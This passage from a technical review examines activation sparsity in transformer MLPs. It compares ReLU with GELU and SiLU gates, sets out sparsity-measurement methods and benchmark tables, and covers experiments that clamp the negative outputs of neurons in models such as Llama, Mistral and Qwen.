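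In 2026, Peng and colleagues derived an exact equation that links sparsity to flatness. Consider an MLP that processes a single token x. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's input weights is x times the gradient with respect to its output if the neuron is active, and zero otherwise. Squaring these gradients, adding them up over the layer and rearranging gives

number of active neurons = G / (‖x‖² · m)

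where G is the squared length of the gradient for all the layer's input weights and m is the mean squared gradient with respect to the outputs of the active neurons. Averaged over the training set, G equals a measure of flatness that the paper introduces. To handle many tokens that share the same weights, the proof treats each token as if it had its own copy of the MLP.

This equation holds for any ReLU network, including an untrained one with half its neurons active, so it doesn't explain sparsity on its own. The explanation depends on how the quantities change during training. In a ReLU ViT, the measure of flatness rose, which indicates a less flat minimum, but the ratio fell because the denominator rose faster. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the quantities behave this way.

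Their most useful experiment for comparing activation functions separates zero output from zero slope, which coincide in ReLU. They trained ViTs with activation functions that have a flat stretch where the output is not zero. In most MLP blocks, at least 70% of the slopes became zero while at least 70% of the outputs stayed non-zero. Training therefore seems to favour the flat part of the curve, even when the output is large. They designed the functions to amplify this effect, with abrupt changes of slope at the edges of the flat stretch, so it may be weaker for ordinary activation functions.

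### From ReLU neurons to GELU neurons

ViT normally uses GELU. Li and colleagues trained it with ReLU instead so that they could count exact zeros. Accuracy on ImageNet-21k hardly changed, at 47.78% with GELU and 47.58% with ReLU. Their sparsity measurements therefore describe models trained with ReLU, and the similar accuracy does not establish how neurons in the original GELU model behave.

Their one piece of evidence about GELU is a plot of one layer's pre-activations in BERT Base after training with different activation functions. With GELU, most pre-activations moved below zero, much as they did with ReLU. With tanh, an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends and steep at zero, the distribution looked different, the network was not sparse, and accuracy was worse. The shift below zero is therefore not unique to ReLU, but the plot doesn't show whether the GELU pre-activations lie in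 the dip or far enough below zero for the outputs to be negligible.

The theories don't settle it either. If we repeat the first-step calculation with GELU, the term z_i ‖w_i‖² becomes

GELU(z_i) GELU′(z_i) ‖w_i‖²

For positive pre-activations, the product of GELU's output and slope is positive, so the push is still downwards. Between −0.75 and 0, the output is negative and the slope is positive, so the push is upwards, towards zero. Below −0.75, both are negative and the push is downwards again, into the tail. The push is weak on the negative side. At −0.4, it is about one-thirtieth as strong as at +1. At the start of training, GELU neurons should therefore experience much the same downward pressure as ReLU neurons when active, but very little pressure to leave the dip once they are in it.

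The preference for flat parts of the curve is equally ambiguous, because GELU is flat both far below zero, where it closely matches ReLU, and at the bottom of its dip, where it differs most from ReLU.

In the only direct test of these theories on GELU, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a ViT on images and captions with their flatness-seeking method. The number of active GELU neurons didn't fall as they strengthened the method, although the number of active ReLU neurons had in their smaller networks. The test may have missed a change, since a neuron can become active on fewer inputs and still be in use somewhere in the training set.

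## Near-zero activations in GELU and SiLU models

Counting exact zeros works for ReLU models but tells us almost nothing about GELU and SiLU models. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 96% to 97% of activations were exactly zero in OPT, which uses ReLU, compared with about 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses SiLU. Falcon's 1% probably comes from rounding. As the input becomes more negative, GELU's output approaches zero so quickly that a computer soon stores it as exactly zero, while SiLU still returns about −0.0005 at a pre-activation of −10.

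In GELU and SiLU models, researchers instead measure functional sparsity, the share of activations they can set to zero with little loss in performance. The result depends on which activations they remove, in what order, and how much loss they accept. These choices give figures between 17% and 84% for models of the same general design.

### Ways to measure functional sparsity

In a gated neuron with gate pre-activation g, one could call several numbers the activation: the gate's output SiLU(g), the value u of the linear branch, or their product

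s = SiLU(g) · u

which papers call the intermediate activation. Setting either SiLU(g) or u to zero removes the neuron's whole contribution, so the methods differ mainly in which number decides what to remove.

The simplest rule is a threshold on magnitude. In CATS, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, a neuron stays active if

|SiLU(g)| ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed number for each layer, chosen in advance on sample text so that a set share of gate outputs falls below it. TEAL, a method from 2025, applies thresholds in two places, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, explain. It first zeroes small entries of the vector x that enters the MLP, and then zeroes small values of s. A fixed threshold lets the number of active neurons vary from token to token. When Liu and colleagues set thresholds for about 70% sparsity in their own method, the sparsity of a typical layer ran from 64%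 at the 10th percentile of tokens to 81% at the 90th.

A threshold on each neuron separately takes no account of how the removed contributions add up. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, measure the combined error instead. Let n_i be the vector that neuron i adds to the residual stream, which is s_i times its output weights, and let D be the set of neurons whose vectors are shorter than some length ε. The cumulative error of tail truncation (CETT) is

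CETT = ‖Σ_{i in D} n_i‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

CETT is the length of the sum of the removed neurons' output vectors, divided by the length of the layer's output. To find a layer's sparsity, Zhang and colleagues fix a maximum CETT, search for the largest ε that respects it, and count the neurons in D. Because CETT uses the vectors' sum, it accounts for how far they align or cancel, which a threshold on single neurons does not.

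Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a rule that needs no sample text and works on any vector in the layer. For a vector v and a fraction p, their top-p rule keeps the smallest set K of entries for which

Σ_{i in K} |v_i| ≥ p · Σ_i |v_i|

and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity is the share of entries outside K. They apply the same p to every layer, lower it step by step, and record the model's average accuracy on nine question-answering and text-completion tasks. The highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy is its critical sparsity.

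As an example, take a SwiGLU layer with eight gate outputs:

3.0, 0.9, 0.10, 0.05, −0.03, −0.20, −0.25, −0.27

Their absolute values add up to 4.80, so with p = 0.9 the retained entries must total at least 4.32. The two largest total 3.90, including −0.27 raises the total to 4.17, and including −0.25 raises it to 4.42, which is enough. Four of the eight entries remain, so the sparsity is 50%. ReLU gates given the same pre-activations would also set four outputs to zero, but not the same four. ReLU would remove −0.25 and −0.27, which top-p keeps, and keep the two small positive outputs, which top-p removes. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's inactive neurons are the ones ReLU would turn off.

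### How much sparsity models tolerate

In Llama-2 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons contribute short vectors and a few contribute long ones. After they corrected for the vectors' growth with depth, the distribution of lengths was much the same in every layer. Removing the 70% of neurons with the shortest vectors gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered average benchmark performance by about 1%. Removing 95% lowered it by more than 5%.

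Szatkowski and colleagues compared several vectors in 13 pretrained models. The table gives the critical sparsity of each, in percent. The "input" column is for x, the vector that enters the MLP.

| Model | Intermediate activations | Gate outputs | Linear branch | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59 | 29 | 40 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 42 | 42 | 43 |
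| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 53 | 42 | 51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 27 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 26 | 37 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 28 | 31 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47 | 17 | 29 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71 | 40 | 43 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61 | 37 | 43 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72 | 48 | 52 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 40 | 52 | 54 |

Intermediate activations tolerate the most sparsity in every model. Tolerance generally rises with size, most clearly in Gemma 3, where it rises from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. The instruction-tuned version of the largest Gemma reaches 84%. In Qwen2.5, the 3B and 14B models each tolerate more than the next larger model in the table. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's depth and width don't always increase together. The 14B model has more layers than the 7B model (48 compared with 28) but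 fewer neurons per layer.

Larger models may tolerate more sparsity because they have more negligible neurons, or because the same error harms them less. Zhang and colleagues' results support the second explanation for SiLU models. In Llama-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, removing a given share of neurons caused a similar relative error at every size, whereas in versions converted to ReGLU, the error shrank as the models grew. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models keep their accuracy at lower values of p, which means they can lose a larger share of the total magnitude. However, larger models' activations also spread over fewer directions relative to the layer's width, which suggests that the activations also change somewhat with size.

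The activation function itself affects functional sparsity. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with the same data and settings but different activation functions. At the same CETT, the SwiGLU model was less sparse than the ReLU, ReGLU and squared ReLU models. The performance of all four began to fall steeply at a CETT of about 0.2. The smooth curve therefore seems to leave fewer neurons negligible, so a SwiGLU model differs from a ReGLU model by more than having small values in place of exact zeros.

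A small loss of accuracy on multiple-choice and short-answer tasks is weak evidence that a simplified MLP still computes the same thing. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to Gemma 3 12B at 40% sparsity, the average score on six benchmarks fell only from 77.9 to 77.6, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 36. In the other nine models they tested, perplexity at this setting rose by less than 10%. Gemma 3 also has the highest critical sparsity in the table above, so some of its apparent tolerance may be an artifact of measuring accuracy.

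### Sparsity in vectors that no activation function has touched

In 10 of the 13 models in the table, gate outputs tolerate less sparsity than the input vector, which has passed through no activation function. The exceptions are Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 3B and 14B, where gate outputs tolerate more, but by at most about two percentage points. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the input vector tolerates 25 percentage points more than the gate outputs. If the activation function closed most gates and left most of the layer inactive, as a common intuition holds, gate outputs should tolerate much more sparsity than the input.

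This comparison is imperfect, because the input vector is shorter than the vector of gate outputs and removing one input entry affects every neuron. The linear branch is a better match for the gate. It also has one value per neuron, comes from the same input, and differs mainly in having no activation function. The linear branch tolerates more sparsity than the gate in 11 of the 13 models. The gate does at least as well only in the two largest Gemma models, and in the 12B model the gate and the linear branch are practically equal.

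So why would a vector that has been through no activation function tolerate 40% sparsity? Much of the answer is that small entries contribute little to any bell-shaped distribution. Liu and colleagues found that the input vectors in Qwen3-8B are roughly normal. For a normal distribution with mean zero, removing the smallest fraction q of entries leaves

1 − q + 2z φ(z)

of the vector's squared length, where φ is the normal density and z is the cutoff in standard deviations. Removing the smallest 40% leaves 96.5%. A random vector would pass this test, so a critical sparsity of 40% is no sign that anything in the network has switched off.

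Intermediate activations are more concentrated. Liu and colleagues found that their distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, close to a Laplace distribution. In a Laplace distribution, the largest 30% of entries account for 88% of the squared length, compared with 78% in a normal distribution. But multiplication alone can produce this kind of shape. The product of two independent normal variables also has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, because it is small whenever either factor is small. A gated layer with no activation function would therefore probably have sparse intermediate activations by these measures, so even the highest figures in the table are poor evidence that the gates behave like ReLU.

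Methods that speed up models by choosing which neurons to skip provide another test. Liu and colleagues compared four that work without retraining. CATS ranks neurons by the size of the gate output, |SiLU(g)|. COUNTDOWN, which Cheon and Kang published in 2025, ranks them by the size of the linear branch, |u|. TEAL removes small entries of the input and then small products. Prox estimates each product |s| from a sparse input and 4-bit weights, which takes little compute. It uses the estimate only to choose neurons, then computes the chosen neurons exactly.

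The table gives average benchmark scores for Qwen3-8B, which scores 76.1 without sparsity. Each percentage is the share of the MLP's computation that a method saves.

| Method | Basis for removal | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | Gate output | 59.6 | 49.9 | 27.6 | – |
| COUNTDOWN | Linear branch | 73.6 | 71.4 | 56.8 | – |
| TEAL | Input, then product | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 63.3 |
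| Prox | Estimated product | 75.7 | 74.6 | 73.3 | 68.6 |

The methods in the 40% column drop similar shares of neurons, so their ways of ranking neurons can be compared fairly directly. CATS and COUNTDOWN must compute one of the three matrices in full, so they drop 60% of neurons to save 40% of the work, while Prox drops 62%. Selecting neurons by the gate loses 16.5 points, by the linear branch 2.5, and by the estimated product 0.4.

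COUNTDOWN scored higher than CATS in all ten models at all three sparsity levels they share, but CATS had better perplexity in three of the models at 40% sparsity, including Qwen3-8B, and in one at 50%. Still, the gate output usually isn't the best single number for deciding which neurons matter in these models, though it should be if SiLU gates worked like switches.

Knowing the exact products would make it possible to remove even more neurons. In a test that ignored the computation needed to find the products, Liu and colleagues kept only the 30% of neurons with the largest |s|, and perplexity rose by less than 3% (about 0.03 nats) in most models. Most neurons can therefore be removed on any given token, but identifying them requires computing both branches.

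The neurons that remain must also have accurate values. When Liu and colleagues used Prox's rough estimates in place of the neurons' actual outputs, Qwen3-8B's score at 70% sparsity fell from 68.6 to 44.3. The estimates are accurate enough to choose which neurons to keep, but not to replace their outputs. Sparsity therefore reduces the number of neurons an analysis has to consider, but doesn't show whether a straight line describes each remaining neuron well.

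### Small outputs and negative pre-activations

A gate can be closed without having a small output, and vice versa. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured both in ten gated models. On 16 short web documents, between 62% and 83% of gates in the middle layers were closed at a given token. Zeroing the half of gate outputs with the smallest magnitudes in every layer, in the style of CATS, raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.35 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 1.06 to 1.42.

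| Model | Closed gates | Rise in loss with the smallest half zeroed (nats) | Random share of open gates with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 0.257 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 0.288 | 9.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 72% | 0.077 | 3.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73% | 0.056 | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 0.207 | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79% | 0.121 | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 83% | 0.349 | 12.0% |
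| Phi-3-mini | 62% | 0.126 | 5.7% |
| OLMo-1B | 62% | 0.231 | 10.2% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 0.154 | 13.1% |

The last column comes from a control experiment in which Dam and Gopalakrishnan zeroed open gates at random until the loss rose by the same amount. The rates are percentages of open gates, which are a minority, so they amount to only about 1% to 4% of all gates. Zeroing the smallest half of the gate outputs raises the loss as much as zeroing a few percent of them at random from among the open gates. Large positive outputs evidently matter far more per neuron than the small outputs a threshold removes, which is consistent with ReLU-like behavior.

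The threshold does not appear to single out closed gates the way ReLU does. Closed gates made up 59% to 85% of the outputs it zeroed, depending on the model, which is close to their 62% to 83% share of all gates. If the two ranges match up model by model, a closed gate is about as likely to survive the threshold as an open one, and most of the surviving gates are closed. The closed gates that were removed were also the weakest, with only 21% to 36% of the closed gates' total magnitude, so at least 64% of that magnitude remained in the model.

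The shape of SiLU explains how this can happen. With a threshold of 0.1, the rule removes gates with pre-activations between about −0.22 and 0.18, where SiLU is close to zero, and those below about −3.5, in the tail. It keeps those between −3.5 and −0.22, which include the bottom of the dip. Removing every closed SiLU gate would require a threshold above 0.278, which would also remove open gates with pre-activations up to about 0.45. A magnitude threshold therefore tends to keep the negative outputs that differ most from ReLU's zeros.

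Zeroing the near-zero activations raises the loss by 0.06 to 0.35 nats, but it also removes many small positive outputs and leaves most of the negative side's magnitude in place. The increase is therefore not an estimate of how much the negative outputs matter. Setting every closed gate to zero, which the next section covers, raises the loss far more.

The share of closed gates also allows a sharper test of the critical sparsity figures. In a ReGLU model, closed gates already output exactly zero, so the top-p rule can remove them at no cost. The critical sparsity of the gate outputs can't be lower than the share of gates that are closed. Three SwiGLU models appear in both studies:

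| Model | Closed gates | Critical sparsity of gate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79% | 34% |

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's shares describe the middle layers, while Szatkowski and colleagues averaged over all layers and used different text, so the rows are not exact comparisons. But these differences probably don't explain gaps of 45 to 63 percentage points. The GELU and SiLU layers tolerate far fewer zeros than a very sparse ReGLU layer, although their gates are negative about as often.

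In plain MLPs, most pre-activations are also negative with either GELU or ReLU, as in Li and colleagues' BERT models. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 79% were negative in Pythia-160m, 85% in GPT-2 and 88% in GPT-2 medium, all of which use GELU. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the figure was 97%, close to the 96% of activations that Mirzadeh and colleagues found to be exactly zero in the same model. The share of positive pre-activations was therefore several times larger in the GELU models than in OPT-1.3B. These figures again don't show how many of the negative pre-activations lie in GELU's dip.

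How many gates close depends partly on what a closed gate outputs. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained 51-million-parameter models that differed only in the scale of SiLU's outputs for negative pre-activations. With those outputs set to zero throughout training, 82% of gates closed, compared with 71% for ordinary SiLU and 58% when the negative outputs were doubled. Fewer gates closed as the negative outputs grew, which suggests that a closed gate's output still matters to the rest of the network. The share of closed gates in a SwiGLU model therefore probably understates how many would close if the same model had been trained with ReLU gates.

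## Removing negative outputs from trained models without retraining

A direct way to test how much a trained model depends on negative outputs is to set a neuron's output to zero whenever its pre-activation is negative, change nothing else, and measure how much worse the model performs. Magnitude thresholds can't measure this dependence because they leave most negative outputs in place. Kong and colleagues zeroed the negative outputs of a small share of the neurons in each layer, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan did so for every MLP neuron in a model at once.

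### Wasserstein neurons

Kong and colleagues chose their neurons by the shape of the pre-activation distribution. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) had found in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* that each linear layer of a language model contains a few neurons whose outputs are far from normally distributed. They named these Wasserstein neurons after the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values of one distribution have to move, on average, to turn it into another.

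To score a neuron, Kong and colleagues run the model on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and record the neuron's pre-activations. They rescale these to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compute their Wasserstein distance from a standard normal distribution. In most of their experiments, the Wasserstein neurons are the 1% of neurons in each layer with the highest scores.

These neurons also tend to pull similar inputs apart, a property that Kong and colleagues measure as mapping difficulty. For random pairs of inputs x_i and x_j with pre-activations z_i and z_j, it is the average of

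(|z_i − z_j| / a) / (‖x_i − x_j‖ / b)

where a is the median difference between pre-activations in the sample and b is the largest distance between inputs. A neuron has a high mapping difficulty if inputs that are close together get very different pre-activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance and the top 1% by mapping difficulty share 80% to 91% of their members, depending on the layer. The overlap with the top 1% by kurtosis is only 15% to 44%.

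Neither measure depends on where zero lies, because rescaling removes the mean and mapping difficulty uses only differences between pre-activations. A high score therefore doesn't show that a neuron's negative outputs matter, since all of its unusual structure could lie above zero. Testing whether the negative outputs matter requires an intervention.

### Clamping a small share of each layer

This intervention uses the clamp from the first section. In a gated MLP, the clamp acts on the gate, so a clamped neuron contributes nothing when its gate is closed. Clamping 1% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B affects about 143 gates in each of its 32 layers, or about 4,600 in total.

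When Kong and colleagues clamped the top 2% of neurons by Wasserstein distance, perplexity doubled in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a rise of about 0.69 nats in loss. In Qwen3 8B, they had to clamp 5% to double perplexity. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity far less in all three models.

Kong and colleagues also measured how many ordinary neurons they had to clamp to do as much damage as clamping the top 1%. Starting with the neurons whose pre-activations were closest to a normal distribution, they had to clamp about 20% of each layer in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. The negative outputs of a Wasserstein neuron therefore matter, on average, 20 to 50 times as much as those of a neuron at the other end of the ranking. Choosing the top neurons by mapping difficulty instead gave a similar result in Llama.

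The negative outputs of most neurons also matter little individually. Half of Mistral's neurons can have all their negative outputs removed with a smaller increase in loss than the 0.69 nats from clamping the top 2%.

### Grammar and other abilities

Two interventions that raise perplexity equally can harm different abilities. Kong and colleagues compared such interventions on two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE, which use pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs in 13 broad categories. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only three constructions: subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items (words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context).

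The table shows the percentage accuracy on both and the average score on eight tests of other abilities, such as commonsense reasoning and answering science questions.

| Model | Neurons clamped in each layer | BLiMP | TSE | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 81.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| | Top 1% | 77.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| | Most normal 40% | 81.5 | 85.9 | 63.3 |
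| | Random 1% | 81.1 | 84.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| | Top 1% | 77.9 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| | Most normal 50% | 82.8 | 87.2 | 65.1 |
| | Random 1% | 83.2 | 84.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 82.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| | Top 1% | 80.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
| | Most normal 20% | 81.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| | Random 1% | 82.4 | 84.7 | 74.8 |

Clamping the top 1% lowers Llama's and Mistral's TSE scores close to chance, while clamping the most normal 40% or 50% slightly improves them. Clamping the top 1% lowers BLiMP scores by only four to five points, so it seems to damage particular constructions more than grammar in general. Llama's BLiMP scores fell most on subject–verb agreement and ellipsis (omitting words that the context supplies).

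Results on ordinary text were similar. Kong and colleagues compared the two clamps in Llama token by token. Clamping the top 1% of neurons made determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles harder to predict than clamping the ordinary neurons did, but it had no such effect on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

On the other eight tests, the pattern reverses in Llama and Mistral. Clamping the ordinary neurons gives the lower score on all of them except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The comparison may be slightly unfair for Llama, because the benchmark runs clamped 40% of neurons when 35% was enough to match perplexity. In Qwen, each clamp gives the lower score on four of the eight tests, and the averages are nearly equal. Clamping the top 1% still lowers grammar scores more, but only Llama and Mistral show a clear split between grammar and the other tests.

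The results for ordinary neurons matter as much for the ReLU approximation as the finding about grammar. Clamping the negative outputs of the 40% of Llama's neurons with the most normal pre-activations lowered its score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, from 81.1% to 60.4%. The model therefore needs even these neurons' negative outputs, at least when many are removed together.

### Different depths below zero

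Kong and colleagues' main example of how a negative output could carry information about grammar is neuron 5176 in the second MLP of Pythia 1.4B, a plain MLP with GELU. They sampled 2,000 tokens from WikiText-2, formed 1,000 random pairs, and ranked the pairs by the difference between the neuron's pre-activations relative to the distance between the inputs. Most of the top ten pairs involved function words. One pair was the preposition "for" and the determiner "the".

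In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron's pre-activation was negative for both words but more negative for one than the other, so the neuron was not on for one word and off for the other.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activations on two inputs are −0.7 and −3. GELU returns about −0.169 for the first and −0.004 for the second, so the layer adds a noticeable multiple of the neuron's output weights for the first input and almost nothing for the second. ReLU returns zero for both, which loses the difference between them. Both inputs also have the same entry in the on/off code, so a method that records only the code could not recover the difference from this neuron.

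Two pre-activations can also be far apart and still give the same GELU output, because the curve falls and then rises again below zero. For example, GELU returns about −0.138 at both −0.4 and −1.2. Kong and colleagues compute mapping difficulty before the activation function, so such a pair would score as well separated even though the rest of the model receives identical outputs. They do note that an appreciable difference remains after GELU in neuron 5176, where one member of a pair tends to lie deep in the tail.

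A plain MLP also limits the size of the signal, because the GELU outputs for two negative pre-activations differ by at most 0.17, while a strongly active neuron may output several units. A gated MLP has no such limit, because its linear branch can enlarge the difference.

Other neurons in the same layer of Pythia are similarly specific. Neuron 1168 separates "and" from other tokens, neuron 4606 separates punctuation, and neuron 5776 separates numbers. Kong and colleagues found the relevant parts of speech far more often in each neuron's 50 most separated pairs than in the text as a whole.

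It is less clear how common the mechanism is. In Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the highest mapping difficulty and the 100 most separated pairs for each. In every layer except the first, at least 30% of these pairs had two negative pre-activations, with the highest share in the second layer. But most pre-activations are negative, so many pairs would have two by chance. If 79% were negative, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan found in the smaller Pythia-160m, two random tokens would both have negative pre-activations 62% of the time, so a 30% share doesn't indicate that a layer separates pairs this way more often than chance would.

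In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the well-separated pairs have one positive and one negative member, a distinction that ReLU would largely preserve. But layers with more pairs of two negative members lost more grammatical accuracy under the clamp. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because the clamp merges these pairs by construction and leaves other pairs at least partly separated.

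Training checkpoints provide better evidence that the negative outputs have a function. The Wasserstein neurons of the Pythia models develop their unusual distributions within about 25,000 training steps, or 50 billion tokens. Kong and colleagues clamped the same 5% of neurons at successive checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B and measured the loss of accuracy on BLiMP and TSE. The loss grew as the neurons' distributions moved further from normal. It showed little or no trend when they clamped random neurons, or enough ordinary ones to produce the same perplexity, so greater fragility at later checkpoints alone doesn't explain the growth. These checkpoints also extend the result on grammar to a plain GELU model.

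### Changing the sign of the outputs

Clamping a neuron's negative outputs to zero could do damage by removing their variation, or only by removing their average, which a bias could replace in a plain MLP. In a gated MLP, a constant gate output times the linear branch is a linear function of the input, which would also be easy to add back. Fixing each neuron's negative outputs at their average instead of at zero could separate the two effects. If the damage persisted, the variation would be responsible.

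Kong and colleagues tried three other changes, none of which isolates the effect of the average. Using ReLU on the positive side alone hardly changed perplexity. Even in Wasserstein neurons, the ones whose negative outputs matter most, zeroing the positive outputs did more damage than zeroing the negative ones.

The third change kept the size of each negative output but reversed its sign, so that −0.2 became +0.2. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, an increase in loss of about 5.9 nats. This did more damage than zeroing the same neurons' positive outputs. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. Reversing the sign largely preserves the overall size of the layer's output, so the damage probably doesn't come from disturbing the normalisation in later layers.

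A simpler reading is that the reversal is a larger version of the clamp. Raising −0.2 to 0 changes the output by 0.2, and raising it to +0.2 changes it by 0.4 in the same direction. If damage grew with the square of the change, doubling the change would do four times the damage, or about 2.8 nats given the 0.69 nats from the 2% clamp in Llama and Mistral. The actual damage is about twice that. Much of the collapse may therefore reflect the size of the change, and the rest may arise because damage grows faster than the square. The model depends on these outputs being negative, but 2,277 is a poor measure of how much it depends on them in normal operation.

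### Removing every negative output

Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the negative outputs from every gate in the ten gated models listed in the previous section. This raised the loss on the same 16 documents from between 2.0 and 2.7 nats to between 3.9 and 13.3 nats, so perplexity more than tripled even in the least affected model. At the upper end, the predictions were worse than giving every token equal probability, which would give a loss of only 12.5 nats even with Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the largest of the ten.

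So the negative outputs of a whole model are not small enough to ignore. This doesn't show that they are especially important, because removing anything on this scale might break a model. To check, Dam and Gopalakrishnan left the closed gates alone and zeroed open gates at random. At each token, every open gate's chance of being zeroed equaled the closed gates' share of the total magnitude of the gate outputs. These models broke too, with losses between 4.4 and 10.0 nats.

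This control matches the proportion removed, but it removes less of the total magnitude. If closed gates account for a share c of the total, zeroing them all removes c. Zeroing open gates with probability c removes, on average, a share c of the open gates' magnitude, which is c(1 − c) of the total. For the rough distribution of Llama 7B's gate pre-activations in an earlier section, c is about 46%, so the control would remove only about 25% of the total.

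Because the models still broke, a given amount of positive output is probably at least as important as the same amount of negative output. The comparison is imperfect, however, because random zeroing adds noise that differs from token to token, while removing the closed gates is a consistent change. The magnitude of a gate's output also doesn't measure how much the neuron contributes, since that depends on the linear branch too.

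### Why the damage grows

Removing negative outputs discards any information they carried. It also gives later layers a residual stream unlike any they received in training, so those layers may perform badly even if the missing outputs carried nothing useful. The shift is large because most gates are closed at any given token. This mismatch explains a loss of 13.3 nats much more easily than missing information does, since a model that had only lost information should do no worse than guessing. Further training repairs much of the damage, as the section on converting models to ReLU describes, which also suggests that the mismatch causes a large part of it.

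Errors also accumulate across layers. Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and clamped the top 1% of neurons in one group at a time. Clamping the early groups had the largest effect. Clamping fewer than 600 neurons, all in the first four layers, raised the error on negative polarity items in TSE by 20%. When they started from the bottom group and clamped one more group at a time, grammatical errors rose with each addition.

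Small errors in every neuron of every layer don't necessarily accumulate into a large one. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) replaced GELU with a close approximation in all 12 layers of GPT-2 without retraining, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 29.249 to 29.314, an increase of about 0.002 nats in loss. The difference between ReLU and SiLU reaches 0.28 before the linear branch multiplies it, and seems to be well outside the range transformers can tolerate.

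One way to make the error smaller is to sharpen the curve before replacing it with ReLU. In *λ-GELU*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) use the function x Φ(λx), whose maximum distance from ReLU is 0.17/λ. They gradually raise λ during training, then swap in ReLU without updating the weights further, and report that this makes the swap less disruptive. The smaller gap could explain this, but so could the weights adapting as λ rises.

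The accuracy of an analysis that treats negative outputs as zero depends on how large a change this makes and which neurons it affects. Clamping a random 1% of neurons left Llama's benchmark scores almost unchanged, so ignoring the negative outputs of one randomly chosen neuron will usually introduce little error. But people don't choose neurons to study at random, and a neuron with unusual pre-activations or a role in grammar is more likely to be an exception. Researchers can check for unusual pre-activations by computing the neuron's Wasserstein distance, which requires only a sample of text.

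An analysis of a whole layer treats every neuron in it as a ReLU neuron, including the few whose negative outputs matter most. Neither set of experiments tested this case directly. Kong and colleagues clamped a fraction of the neurons in each layer, while Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the negative outputs from all layers together. Clamping every neuron in one layer should do less damage than clamping all layers, since errors from other layers would not add to it. But Llama's first few layers were sensitive to the loss of just 1% of their neurons' negative outputs, so the damage probably depends heavily on the layer.

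## What gated neurons write when their gates are closed

Clamping experiments show that trained models depend on the negative outputs of GELU and SiLU, but they don't show what those outputs do. In a gated MLP, the sign of the activation partly explains this. A neuron that amplifies something in the residual stream when its gate is open weakly suppresses the same thing when its gate is closed. Most gates are closed at any given token, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the combined effect is large enough to change how neighbouring layers interact.

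### Four sign combinations

A SwiGLU neuron adds SiLU(g) · u · w_out to the residual stream, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x. Since g and u can each be positive or negative, there are four cases.

| Gate g | Linear branch u | A SwiGLU neuron | A ReGLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | adds w_out | adds w_out |
| Positive | Negative | subtracts w_out | subtracts w_out |
| Negative | Positive | weakly subtracts w_out | adds nothing |
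| Negative | Negative | weakly adds w_out | adds nothing |

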